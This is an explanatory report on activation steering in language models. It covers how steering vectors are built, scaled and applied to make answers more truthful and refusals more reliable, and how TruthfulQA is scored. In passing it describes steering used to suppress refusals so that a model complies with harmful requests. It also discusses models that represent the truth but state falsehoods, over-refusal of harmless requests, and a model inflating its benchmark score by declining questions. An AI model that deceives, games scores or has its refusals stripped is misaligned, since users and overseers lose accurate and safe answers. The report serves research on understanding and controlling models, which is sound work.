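# Activation steering for truthful answers and reliable refusals in language models: results, failures and open questions

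## What activation steering is and what it is meant to fix

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and puts them through many stages of arithmetic before it produces each word. To steer it, an experimenter adds another list, computed in advance, to these numbers at one or more stages. The model's weights (the billions of numbers learned in training) don't change, so removing the added list restores the model's original behavior.

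*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares activation steering with the two usual ways of adapting a model. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on chosen examples, and prompting changes its input. Steering changes the activations, the internal values the model computes as it processes the input. People have used it to control sentiment, topic and writing style, but much of the interest comes from safety researchers, who hope to make models answer more truthfully and refuse harmful requests more reliably.

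### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. A transformer, the kind of network behind most current models, first turns each token into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, an older 1.5-billion-parameter model used in early steering work, the list has 1,600 entries. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total for each token is called the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers computed for a token at a given layer. After the last layer, the model converts the total for the most recent token into a probability for every possible next token.

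Most layers have two working parts. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens: when the model reads "it", a head may copy over information about the noun that "it" stands for. A feed-forward network then works on each token separately. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, describe each head as adding its own vector to the stream, which gives a simple picture of what a layer does:

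new total = old total + (what each attention head adds) + (what the feed-forward network adds)

Steering adds a vector to an activation that is already a sum of many vectors, and nothing in the sum marks where each one came from. Choosing which vector to add is hard because activations, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes them, are rich in information about the model's computations but opaque to human readers.

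### The basic operation

In the simplest version, the experimenter picks a layer and replaces the activation there:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation the model computes for a token at the chosen layer. The steering vector v is a fixed list of numbers, the same length as h, meant to point towards the behaviour the experimenter wants. The steering strength α (alpha) is a single number that multiplies every entry of v. The result, h′, replaces h, and the remaining layers use it as usual. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour, a negative α pushes it away, and α = 0 leaves it unsteered.

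For example, using three numbers instead of thousands, if h = (2, −1, 0.5), v = (0.3, 0.4, 0) and α = 5, then h′ = (3.5, 1, 0.5). The distance moved is α times the length of v, here 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The same α can therefore move the activation much farther in one experiment than in another, so a reported α means little without the length of v.

The formula also does not account for where the activation started. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) calls this a major limitation because the model may already show some of the target behaviour. Suppose v has length 1, and two prompts produce activations that lie 1 and 6 units along it. Steering with α = 4 moves them to 5 and 10. The end points still differ, so α alone does not determine how the model will behave.

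The formula also doesn't specify which tokens to change. Uniform steering adds the same vector at the same strength to every token of every input. Conditional steering tests the activations first and adds the vector only where they meet a condition, for example where they suggest that a request is harmful.

Some measure of the total disturbance is useful too. A common one is KL divergence, which compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering. If p(t) is the unsteered probability of token t and q(t) the steered one, then

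KL = Σ q(t) log( q(t) / p(t) )

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they part. A large value means that the model has changed a lot, which may or may not be for the worse.

### Where the vectors come from

Most steering vectors start from contrast pairs, which are two inputs or answers that differ, ideally, only in the behaviour of interest. The experimenter runs both through the model, records the activations at one layer and subtracts one from the other. With many pairs, v is usually the difference in means, which is the average activation on the positive examples minus the average on the negative ones. The subtraction removes whatever the positive and negative examples have in common, but it keeps any regular difference between them, including differences other than the behaviour of interest.

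Steering directions can also come from linear probes and sparse autoencoders. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as true or false, from a weighted sum of the entries of an activation. The weights form a direction. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild activations from a few active parts called features, each with its own direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified it, the model's text shifted towards the topic of the bridge.

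Before chatbots, researchers had found that moving an image generator along certain directions made the faces it produced smile. By 2022 Subramani and colleagues were extracting steering vectors from language models, though each vector required its own numerical search. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, avoided this search with activation addition, which makes a vector by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another, for example "Hate" from "Love". Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer turned more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions to the topic, compared with about 2% without it. Two months later Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, proposed using such directions more widely, both to read what a model represents and to control it, with honesty as a main example. At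 the end of the year Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one, because a vector from a single pair is quite noisy and the earlier method had worked for only some behaviours. They tested contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 Chat, which had already had safety training, and on seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the merits). Many later papers cite this work as Rimsky et al., after its first author's earlier name.

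The terminology has not settled, and "activation engineering", "representation engineering" and "representation steering" often mean much the same thing. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) prefer "representation engineering" for the whole family because some of the methods in it change weights as well. This report uses "activation steering" only for methods that leave the weights unchanged.

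### Behaviours as directions

Turner and colleagues use the linear representation hypothesis to explain why adding a vector to a transformer's activations can work, when adding numbers to a loosely chosen place in an ordinary program's memory would usually produce nonsense. Under this hypothesis, networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space, the space of all possible activations. They add that the direction for a given feature stays roughly the same across a broad class of inputs. Steering needs both properties, because if the direction for honesty changed with every topic, a vector built from one set of questions would be useless on the next.

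The idea behind steering goes back to word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier language systems assigned to single words. Subtracting the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen" gave nearly the same result as subtracting "man" from "woman", as though adding a single gender vector to a masculine word gave the feminine one. Steering extends this idea from word meanings to properties of whole passages, such as whether an answer is true.

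How believable this claim is depends on the version. The strong version holds that all features are directions, and Lee and colleagues list counterexamples. The weak version, that some features are directions, is hard to refute because a defender can always reply that a failed case was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues argue that the claim is testable only for a specific model, layer, feature and dataset. One of their examples shows how much the choice of feature matters. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small network that had learned the board game Othello from records of play. Probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones were 62–75% accurate, while probes trained to distinguish "my stone" from "your stone" reached 99%.

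Lee and colleagues also separate two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a feature is linearly readable from the activations, and the second is that the model uses the feature when producing its output. A successful probe supports only the first. Steering tests the second by changing the activation and checking whether the output changes accordingly. However, pushing the activation along v may change the output for reasons unrelated to the label on v.

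Ostermann and colleagues consider approximate linearity enough in practice, provided that simply adding a vector has a predictable effect. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) advises against relying on the hypothesis even to that extent, after training a single vector that steered for a different task at each of four strengths. It seems best to treat the hypothesis as a good reason to try a vector, but not to trust it without testing.

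### Truth, honesty and saying nothing

A model can fail to give a true answer for different reasons. Suppose a user asks three models for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. The first represents Sydney as the capital and answers "Sydney", which is an honest mistake. The second represents Canberra as the capital but lies and answers "Sydney", perhaps because a prompt gave it a reason to mislead. The third replies "I have no comment", which is not false but doesn't help the user.

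Zou and colleagues define truthfulness as saying what is true of the world, and honesty as saying what the model itself represents as true, whether or not it is right. A model can therefore be truthful by accident while being dishonest. For example, it might represent Sydney as Australia's capital but say "Canberra" in order to deceive. They also point out that most truthfulness tests check only whether the output is correct, so a false answer gets the same score whether the model is mistaken or lying.

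Informativeness is whether an answer tells the user anything. It needs its own score because otherwise the safest policy would be to decline every question. TruthfulQA, a widely used set of questions that invite common misconceptions, multiplies a truthfulness score by an informativeness score, so a model that always replies "I have no comment" scores zero.

Steering is unlikely to supply a fact that a model lacks, and Turner and colleagues doubt that their method could teach a model a new skill. Steering is more promising when the model's activations contain the right answer but its output doesn't. Li and colleagues, whose inference-time intervention steers selected attention heads towards true answers, found such a gap in Meta's LLaMA 7B. On TruthfulQA, they report a 40% difference between how often a probe of the model's activations could tell true answers from false ones and how often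 the model's own answers were right. That difference probably overstates what steering could recover, because judging a supplied answer is easier than producing one, and random guessing would already give a true-or-false probe 50% accuracy.

### Refusals that fail in both directions

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help breaking into someone's account. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past that training, for instance by presenting the request as fiction. Over-refusal is the opposite failure, where the model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process.

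The usual measure of how well a model refuses harmful requests is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test set that the model complies with. On its own, this rate is as easy to game as truthfulness, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score of zero. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measures false refusals, in which the model refuses harmless requests.

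Steering can target refusals by using the refusal direction, a direction along which activations differ between requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers. Adding this direction to the activations should make refusals more likely, and subtracting it should make them less likely. Researchers have pursued the second effect too. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, chose their steering targets to match existing research, and one of them was increasing harmfulness. A fair amount of what is known about steering refusals therefore comes from work that tried to suppress them, and success at that does not show that steering toward refusal makes a model reliably safer.

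### Why people want it, and what it requires

Steering takes little data or computation to set up. Activation addition can work from a single pair of prompts, and Zou and colleagues say that 5 to 128 examples are typically enough for their way of finding a direction. Fine-tuning needs extra memory and computation to work out how each trainable weight should change, while simple steering vectors need only ordinary runs of the model. Panickssery and colleagues built a vector for Llama 2 in under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. Building the vector therefore took at most a quarter of the processor time, although neither job is demanding at that size.

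Unlike the wording of a prompt, the steering strength α can also be adjusted continuously. Wehner and colleagues note that an operator can switch steering on or off or set it separately for each request.

Adding a steering vector takes almost no extra computation. A transformer does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or about 3 billion for GPT-2-XL. Adding a scaled vector of 1,600 entries at one layer takes about 3,200 more, around a millionth of that total. Wehner and colleagues say that no method in the family needs extra inference steps, which is slightly too strong because one variant in Zou and colleagues computes a new vector for every input by running it under two contrasting prompts.

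Low compute requirements alone do not make steering better than the alternatives. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning baselines, on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. No activation steering method had a stronger effect than their main prompting baseline without causing greater side effects overall. The study targeted 500 general concepts and measured truthfulness and refusal only as side effects, so the result does not directly show how well steering works when honesty or refusal is the goal.

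Steering also requires access to a model's activations, which must be read at the chosen layer and overwritten as the model runs. Turner and colleagues observe that commercial APIs generally do not allow this. Steering is therefore available to a model's developer and to anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights, and the experiments described here mostly use such models (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-2). The user must also choose the layer and the steering strength, which Turner and colleagues concede makes their method less convenient than writing a prompt.

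## Building a steering vector and choosing where and how strongly to apply it

In most steering experiments, the experimenter computes a direction from contrast pairs, chooses which layer and tokens to steer and how strongly, and then steers the model. A strength that scores well on the pairs used to compute the direction may not score well on other data. Careful experimenters therefore split their examples, using one part to compute the direction, another to choose the settings, and a third only to report results.

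Siu and colleagues call the stages direction generation, direction selection and direction application. These distinctions help when reading papers, because a method's name often refers to only one stage. "Difference in means" is strictly a way to compute a direction, but some papers use the term for a complete method that also specifies where and how to apply the direction.

### Writing the pairs and recording activations

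For honesty, a contrast pair might be a question followed by a true answer and the same question followed by a false one. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, got closely matched pairs by running inputs with and without an instruction, such as a length limit or a required word. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, where both versions contain the same question and options and differ only in the letter chosen at the end. The experimenter then has to vary which letter marks the target behaviour, because otherwise the vector will partly represent the letter itself.

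The model computes an activation for every token at every layer, so the experimenter also has to choose which tokens to use. In multiple-choice pairs, the answer letter is the obvious choice. For longer answers, some researchers use the last token and others average over many. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) averaged over all the tokens of each input. Averaging reduces noise, but it can include tokens from before the behaviour appears, such as those of the question.

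### Difference in means, with a worked example

The simplest way to turn these records into a direction is the difference in means:

v = (average of h over positive examples) − (average of h over negative examples)

This needs no training and has no settings to tune.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and that honest examples average (3, 1) while dishonest ones average (1, 1). The steering vector is then v = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). The first number tracks honesty, and the second tracks something unrelated, such as the topic. Adding v at strength 1 moves a token at (1.5, 4) to (3.5, 4), from near the dishonest average to slightly past the honest one. The same addition moves a token at (2.6, 4), which was already close to the honest average, to (4.6, 4), well beyond the typical range of the honest examples. No single strength suits both tokens, because bringing the first number to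 exactly 3 would take a strength of 0.75 for one and 0.2 for the other.

One way around this is to set the amount of honesty instead of adding to it. Let u be v rescaled to length 1, here (1, 0). The dot product h·u, which multiplies matching entries and sums them, gives the position of h along that direction. Course notes from Northeastern University use the same formula to measure how strongly an activation represents a concept. Directional ablation removes this component:

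h′ = h − (h·u)u

Removing the direction moves both example tokens to (0, 4). Their first coordinate is now below the dishonest average of 1, so removing a direction doesn't necessarily make the model neutral about it. Affine methods add back a fixed amount after the removal. If that amount is the honest average of 3, both tokens move to (3, 4). Other methods change only tokens that look misaligned.

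### Other ways of getting a direction

A linear probe can supply the direction too. The usual kind, logistic regression, estimates the probability that an activation belongs to a positive example as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The steering vector is w, usually rescaled to length 1. In favour of the probe, its training takes account of how the entries of an activation vary together, so it often separates the two classes better than the difference in means does. But a good direction for telling examples apart can be a poor one for moving them. Take the same two averages as before, and suppose that within each class the two numbers have equal spread and a correlation of 0.5. The ideal probe weights are then proportional to (2, −1). The probe uses the second number to cancel noise in the first, which is sensible for prediction. Adding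 (2, −1) to an activation, however, also lowers the second number, where honest and dishonest examples do not differ at all.

Principal component analysis starts from the difference within each pair, dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻, and looks for the unit vector u along which these differences are largest overall:

maximise Σ (u·dᵢ)²

Because the projections are squared, the order of the examples within a pair does not matter. The experimenter can therefore find the direction without knowing which examples are positive, and needs labels only to decide which way to push along it. Linear artificial tomography, the method of Zou and colleagues, is one such method. However, the direction of largest difference may not be the one the experimenter wants. If half of the pair differences are (2, 3) and half are (2, −3), their mean is (2, 0), which is the honesty direction. The principal component is (0, 1), because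 the unrelated second number differs more within each pair, although in no consistent direction.

Sparse autoencoders don't need contrast pairs. In symbols, they rebuild each activation as

h ≈ b + Σ fⱼdⱼ

where b is a constant vector, dⱼ is the direction of feature j and fⱼ is how active that feature is. The experimenter picks a feature j with a suitable description and steers with dⱼ. The same tool can also take a contrast-based vector apart. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* reports a refusal direction reduced to two features, and comparing average feature values on harmful and harmless texts picked out the same two.

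Descriptions can mislead, though, because they usually come from the texts on which a feature is active, and a feature may be active on honest text without doing much to produce it. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes turning features up and down to check what they mean. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) considers cases where several features have similar descriptions but only one steers the model, and reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict which one it will be. The team presents this as an early result, comparable to remarks at a lab meeting.

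Gradient descent gives up on describing the activations and trains the vector directly. The model's weights stay frozen, and the only adjustable numbers are the entries of v. A typical objective is

minimise −log p(y | x, v) + λ·KL

averaged over examples, where x is a prompt, y is a response that shows the wanted behaviour, and p(y | x, v) is the probability of that response under steering. The KL term penalises changes elsewhere, and λ sets how heavily. Hewitt argues, citing two earlier comparisons, that such vectors steer better than differences in means while keeping the quality of the text. That is plausible, because they are the only vectors discussed so far whose construction takes the model's output into account. They also cost more to build, and any shortcut that makes the training responses likelier will count as success. The worry is greatest when data are scarce. *Do safety-relevant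 LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* examines the extreme case.

### The output vectors of single neurons

A transformer also contains ready-made candidates. Its feed-forward network consists of neurons, each of which computes one number from the current activation and adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream:

feed-forward output = Σ aₙ(h)wₙ

Here aₙ(h) is how strongly neuron n fires and wₙ is its output vector, a column of one of the model's weight matrices. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off. To steer with it, the experimenter adds wₙ at a chosen strength whether or not the neuron would have fired. This requires no training or labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic on open-weight models,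 used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons based on the passages that fire them most, automated descriptions, and readouts of what their output vectors contribute to the model's output. The chosen vectors steered behaviour about as well as trained methods, but the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

That result is surprising because one neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs, which is an old objection to using neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) argues that steering depends on what a neuron writes, which is more consistent than what makes it fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a password-cracking tool called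 John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds the token "John" both times. The sign of the steering vector is easy to get wrong because this neuron adds "John" when its activation is negative. The vector that promotes "John" is therefore −w, and adding w would suppress it.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, add that neurons have most of their influence when they fire unusually strongly, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Descriptions of a neuron based on weak firing are therefore a poor guide to its effect as a steering vector.

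Pushing a single neuron can change what a model says it is. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website, records Qwen3-8B's answers to "Who are you?" with each of the model's 442,368 neurons pushed up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus. But the test used only one prompt. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies also changed when only the batching of the computation changed, so a single striking reply from a steered model is weak evidence about what the vector means.

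### How contrast data mislead

All methods that use contrast pairs depend on the pairs differing in the intended property. Siu and colleagues took their harmful requests from SALADBench, a safety dataset, and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The two sets differ in topic and probably in phrasing as well as in harmfulness, and the subtraction can't separate these differences.

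In the two-number example, suppose the honest examples had also been about science more often, so that their average was (3, 2) instead of (3, 1). The difference in means becomes (2, 1), and steering at strength 1 moves the token at (1.5, 4) to (3.5, 5). Its honesty rises as before, but its topic also shifts, which an honesty test would not measure. Adding more pairs of the same kind would only make the estimate of the wrong vector more precise.

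Having another model write the answers creates a less visible problem. Siu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini produce the incorrect answers for one of their hallucination datasets. If the correct answers come from a different source, the vector may partly encode the difference between two writing styles. Even when one outside model writes both sets of answers, the steered model processes text that it would not have produced, and its activations while processing another model's false statement may differ from its activations while producing its own.

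In one recent case, short synthetic texts gave a better steering direction than the steered model's own outputs, the more obvious source. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was asked to improve the mathematics of the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B and found that it kept getting stuck in loops. GPT-6 Astra wrote short texts with and without repetition and used the contrast to edit the model's weights. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that this edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering, and that a direction from the synthetic texts worked substantially better than one from Qwen's real outputs, probably because long real outputs differ in many ways besides looping. The result may not carry over to honesty, because an intention to deceive is harder to fake in a few lines than repetition.

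Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, then looked for a direction separating the two copies' activations. In four of five models, a linear probe reached an AUC of 1.0. (AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. Probes told those copies apart almost perfectly too, with AUCs of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer on. Fine-tuning therefore leaves a detectable trace in the activations whatever the training content, a problem most studies would have missed. This trace was nearly perpendicular to the honesty direction, which is reassuring, but the perfect AUC could not have shown that.

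Zolfaghari also tested the honesty direction on paraphrases of held-out questions, and the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, so whatever the direction captured depended heavily on wording.

Two checks that take little compute can catch some of this before any steering. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering works better when the activation differences from individual pairs point in similar directions, and when positive and negative activations are well separated. If the differences point in many different directions, there may be no single direction to find. Passing these checks is less informative than failing them. Zolfaghari's classes were almost perfectly separated, but the direction still gave no reliable steering effect, because a consistent difference in format or wording separates the classes just as well as a consistent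 difference in honesty. A paraphrase test is a better guard against mistaking one for the other.

### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Siu and colleagues tried every second layer between 25% and 80% of the way through the model, or about nine layers in a 32-layer model. They cited earlier findings that steering works best in the middle. The usual explanation is that early layers have not yet combined the words into anything like a truthful or untruthful statement, and that few layers remain to act on a change made near the end.

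Zolfaghari's experiment suggests that probe accuracy is a bad way to choose a steering layer. Zolfaghari steered at the layer where the probe did best, which was layer 1, 2 or 3 in four of the models and layer 23 of 24 in the fifth. These layers are all outside the middle range, so the weak steering results may be due as much to the layer as to the direction. Steering at each candidate layer and scoring the output takes longer, but it directly measures how well steering works at that layer.

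The choice of tokens varies as well. Some methods change the prompt's tokens and the answer's, and others only what comes after the instruction. Siu and colleagues' versions of five common methods show how many combinations are in use:

| Method | How it gets the direction | What it does to the activation | Tokens | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | Difference in means | Removes the component | All | All |
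| Affine concept editing (ACE) | Difference in means | Removes it, then adds back a reference amount | All | One |
| Contrastive activation addition (CAA) | Difference in means, from multiple-choice pairs | Adds the vector | After the instruction | One |
| PCA | Principal components | Adds the vector | All | One |
| Linear artificial tomography (LAT) | Principal components of differences | Adds the vector | All | A series |

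Three of the five methods compute the direction in the same way but performed very differently. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards complying with harmful requests, they scored each method by dividing its effect by its side effects on other behaviour. Affine concept editing scored 7.72, DIM 6.50 and contrastive activation addition 0.87. The prompt format also differed, so the gap isn't due only to how the direction was applied. Still, it shows that comparing named methods can't establish which way of computing directions is best. Siu and colleagues found that no method was best overall. DIM and affine concept editing did well on harmfulness and bias, and the two methods based on principal components looked promising against hallucination in some models.

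Steering can also act on individual attention heads, as inference-time intervention does.

### Choosing the strength

How hard to push depends on how large the activations already are, and this differs a great deal between models. At the layers Zolfaghari steered, the average activation had a length of about 29 in Qwen2.5-7B and 126 in Gemma-2-9B. A step of length 10 is 35% of the one and 8% of the other. Zolfaghari's pilot nevertheless used the same fixed strength everywhere. It produced negligible or inconsistent effects, with exactly zero change in two of seven runs, and Zolfaghari abandoned it for a scaled version:

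h′ = h + αr(v/‖v‖)

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v and r is the average length of an activation at that layer, so α = 1 adds a vector as long as a typical activation. The *Neuron Persona Library* scales by the median length instead, leaving out the prompt's first token because its activation is often abnormally large.

As strength grows, results usually improve and then get worse. A small push leaves the most likely next token as it was. A larger one brings out the behaviour. Past some point the vector swamps everything else, for a reason that follows from how transformers work. They rescale activations to a standard size before each layer's components use them, so the components respond mainly to an activation's direction, and as α grows

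(h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖ → v / ‖v‖

The right-hand side does not depend on h, so the rest of the network starts to receive nearly the same input for every token. In the two-number example, the token (1.5, 4) rescaled to length 1 is (0.35, 0.94). Steering it with α = 10 and then rescaling gives (0.98, 0.18), which loses most of the information in the second number.

Zolfaghari's scaled experiment seems to have steered strongly enough to break down the output. It added the dishonesty direction to the honest copy of each model at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 times the average activation length. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers scored as incorrect rose from 53% without steering to 80% at strength 1. But it also rose to 78% at strength −1, which should have made the model more honest. Zolfaghari read five outputs per setting, and most of those from steered Llama repeated a single token or short string.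 The scoring compared each output with reference answers by similarity of meaning, which gives no useful result on gibberish. When steering in opposite directions changes a score in the same way, that is a good sign that the text has broken down. Zolfaghari drew no causal conclusion and suggested trying smaller steps between 0 and 1.

Some researchers blame the change in length itself. According to *A geometric account of activation steering through angle*, they object that adding a vector can change an activation's length so much that it no longer resembles anything the model normally computes. Spherical steering instead rotates the activation towards v and keeps its length fixed. It has beaten simple addition on several benchmarks, though the same post notes that those studies did not establish whether keeping the length exactly constant was what helped. A drawback of rotation is that it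 can shrink parts of the activation unrelated to v. In the small example, adding v to (1.5, 4) lengthens it from 4.3 to 5.3 and leaves the unrelated second number at 4. Rotating it to the same final angle without the lengthening gives about (2.8, 3.2), so the second number falls to 3.2. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* treats steering methods as differing mainly in how they combine these changes of angle and length, which seems better than asking which change is harmless.

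Strength can also depend on the input. GPT-6 Astra's edit pushed along a fixed direction with a strength that depended linearly on the current activations. ZhiW's group generalised this edit by training a "sensing vector" to determine the strength, which improved the results further. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that a given vector's effect varies from one input to the next, so adjusting the strength for each input can help.

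Experimenters try a grid of layers and strengths on held-out data and keep the setting that scores best without disturbing the model too much. Siu and colleagues set the limit at a KL divergence of 0.1 on ordinary instructions. (Their paper says they removed settings below 0.1, but that would discard the mildest ones, so they presumably removed those above it.) A separate fluency check would have caught Llama's repetitions. The post on single-example vectors reports an attempt to score steered outputs by the probability an ordinary base model assigns them. But a language model can also assign high probability to repetitive text, so it is still worth reading a sample of the outputs.

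Luck can also inflate the best score in a grid search. With 60 test questions per setting, as in Zolfaghari's experiment, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 6.5 percentage points. If someone tried 50 settings that had no effect, and their errors were independent, the best score would be expected to exceed the true rate by nearly 15 points. Errors at neighbouring settings tend to be correlated, so the real figure is smaller, but it is large enough to explain many modest gains. The chosen setting therefore needs a final test on questions that played no part in the search.

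### Hewitt's counterexamples

Scaling a vector up and down assumes that a harder push gives more of the same behaviour, at least until the text falls apart. Hewitt tests this assumption, along with the related one that adding two vectors combines their effects. Both come from a 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic, under the names "intensity as scaling" and "composition as addition". The note is about how models represent features. Applied to steering, and somewhat simplified, the assumptions say that if eₖ(v) is how far adding v shifts the model towards task k, then

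eₖ(αv) = α·eₖ(v)

eₖ(v₁ + v₂) = eₖ(v₁) + eₖ(v₂)

Under the first equation, raising α multiplies all of a vector's effects by the same factor, so it can't shift the effect from one task to another. Under the second equation, if two vectors each have no effect on a task, their sum has no effect on it either.

Hewitt found vectors that violate the assumptions that scaling a steering vector changes only the strength of its effect and that adding two vectors combines their effects. In one experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent with a KL penalty to find a single direction v and four strengths, each of which steered the model for a different task and not for the other three. One task was to write responses that another language model would judge negative in sentiment. In the other experiment, v₁ steered for one task and v₂ for another, but v₁ + v₂ steered for a third task unrelated to either.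 Some earlier counterexamples came from small networks trained on artificial problems, but Hewitt used ordinary language models and ordinary steering goals.

Activation space can be pictured as divided into regions that the later layers process differently. Moving along v traces a straight line through this space, and training can look for a line that passes through four useful regions in turn. Such lines evidently exist, since the space has thousands of dimensions.

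The experiments show that a direction can steer a model without representing the same single feature at every strength. So if a vector makes a model more honest at strength 2, we can't conclude that it represents honesty or that it will still make the model honest at strength 4, although people often do.

Hewitt trained these vectors specifically to serve as counterexamples, so they do not show that vectors computed in the usual ways behave like this. Hewitt says some directions may still be truly linear. A defender of the linear representation hypothesis might object that trained vectors are unnatural and that differences in means are closer to what the model really uses. Hewitt sees no reason to think so, since averages in spaces of thousands of dimensions are odd objects too. Hewitt invites anyone who disagrees to define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples, and allows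 that such a definition may exist.

This is a fair reply about the hypothesis, but it shows only that some vectors change their effect as the strength rises. Someone using a difference-in-means vector for honesty needs to know how often vectors of that kind do so. Until someone measures this, it is safest to test a vector at every strength at which it will be used, and to test the sum of an honesty vector and a refusal vector as a new vector.

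## Steering for true answers to factual questions

Most experiments on steering for truth use one benchmark, TruthfulQA, and the best result doubled a model's main score on it. A model can raise that score by answering more questions correctly, but also by declining more questions or matching the style of the benchmark's reference answers. Interpreting the gains therefore requires knowing how the benchmark is scored.

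### TruthfulQA and its scores

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA in 2021. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including conspiracies, stereotypes and logical falsehoods, written so that some people would get them wrong because of a common misconception. One question is about what scholars used to think the shape of the Earth was, and the reference answer is that they thought it was round. Each question comes with about three true answers and four false ones.

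In the multiple-choice version, the model doesn't write anything. The experimenter computes how probable the model finds each listed answer. MC1 is the share of questions on which the designated true answer is more probable than every false one. With about four false answers to a question, guessing would score roughly one in five. MC2 gives partial credit:

MC2 = (total probability of the true answers) / (total probability of all listed answers)

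averaged over questions. Suppose the two true answers to a question have probabilities 0.02 and 0.01, and the three false ones have 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. The question counts as a failure under MC1, because a false answer came first, but it scores 0.03/0.08 = 37.5% under MC2.

In the generation version, the model writes its own answer, and a grader decides whether it is true and whether it is informative. Human grading is expensive, so most papers use two fine-tuned language models as judges, one for truth and one for informativeness. The main score, true × informative, is the percentage of answers judged true multiplied by the percentage judged informative. An answer of "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative.

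The multiplication doesn't stop a model from gaining by declining *some* questions, though. Suppose a model's answers are all informative and a share p of them are true. If it starts declining a random fraction f of the questions, its truth score rises to p + f(1 − p) and its informativeness falls to 1 − f, so

score = (1 − f)(p + f(1 − p))

For any p below one half, the product rises at first as f grows, and it peaks at 1/(4(1 − p)). A model that is right 30% of the time can reach about 36% this way without answering any more questions correctly. This happens because truth and informativeness are scored separately, so credit for each can come from different questions. Counting only answers that are both true and informative would fix this.

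### How inference-time intervention works

Li and colleagues designed inference-time intervention in 2023 for LLaMA-7B and two models fine-tuned from it. These models are weak by current standards, but most later work on steering for truth copies the set-up. The procedure is:

1. Join each question to each of its answers, which gives 5,918 labelled pairs. Run them through the model and record what every attention head outputs at the last token.
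2. For each head, train a linear probe on four fifths of the pairs to predict whether the answer is true, and measure its accuracy on the rest.
3. Keep the K heads whose probes are most accurate.
4. For each of these heads, compute a direction θ from false answers to true ones, and the standard deviation σ of the head's outputs along θ.
5. While the model writes its answer, add ασθ to the output of each chosen head at every token.

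In symbols, the attention part of a layer becomes

new total = old total + Σ Q(a + ασθ)

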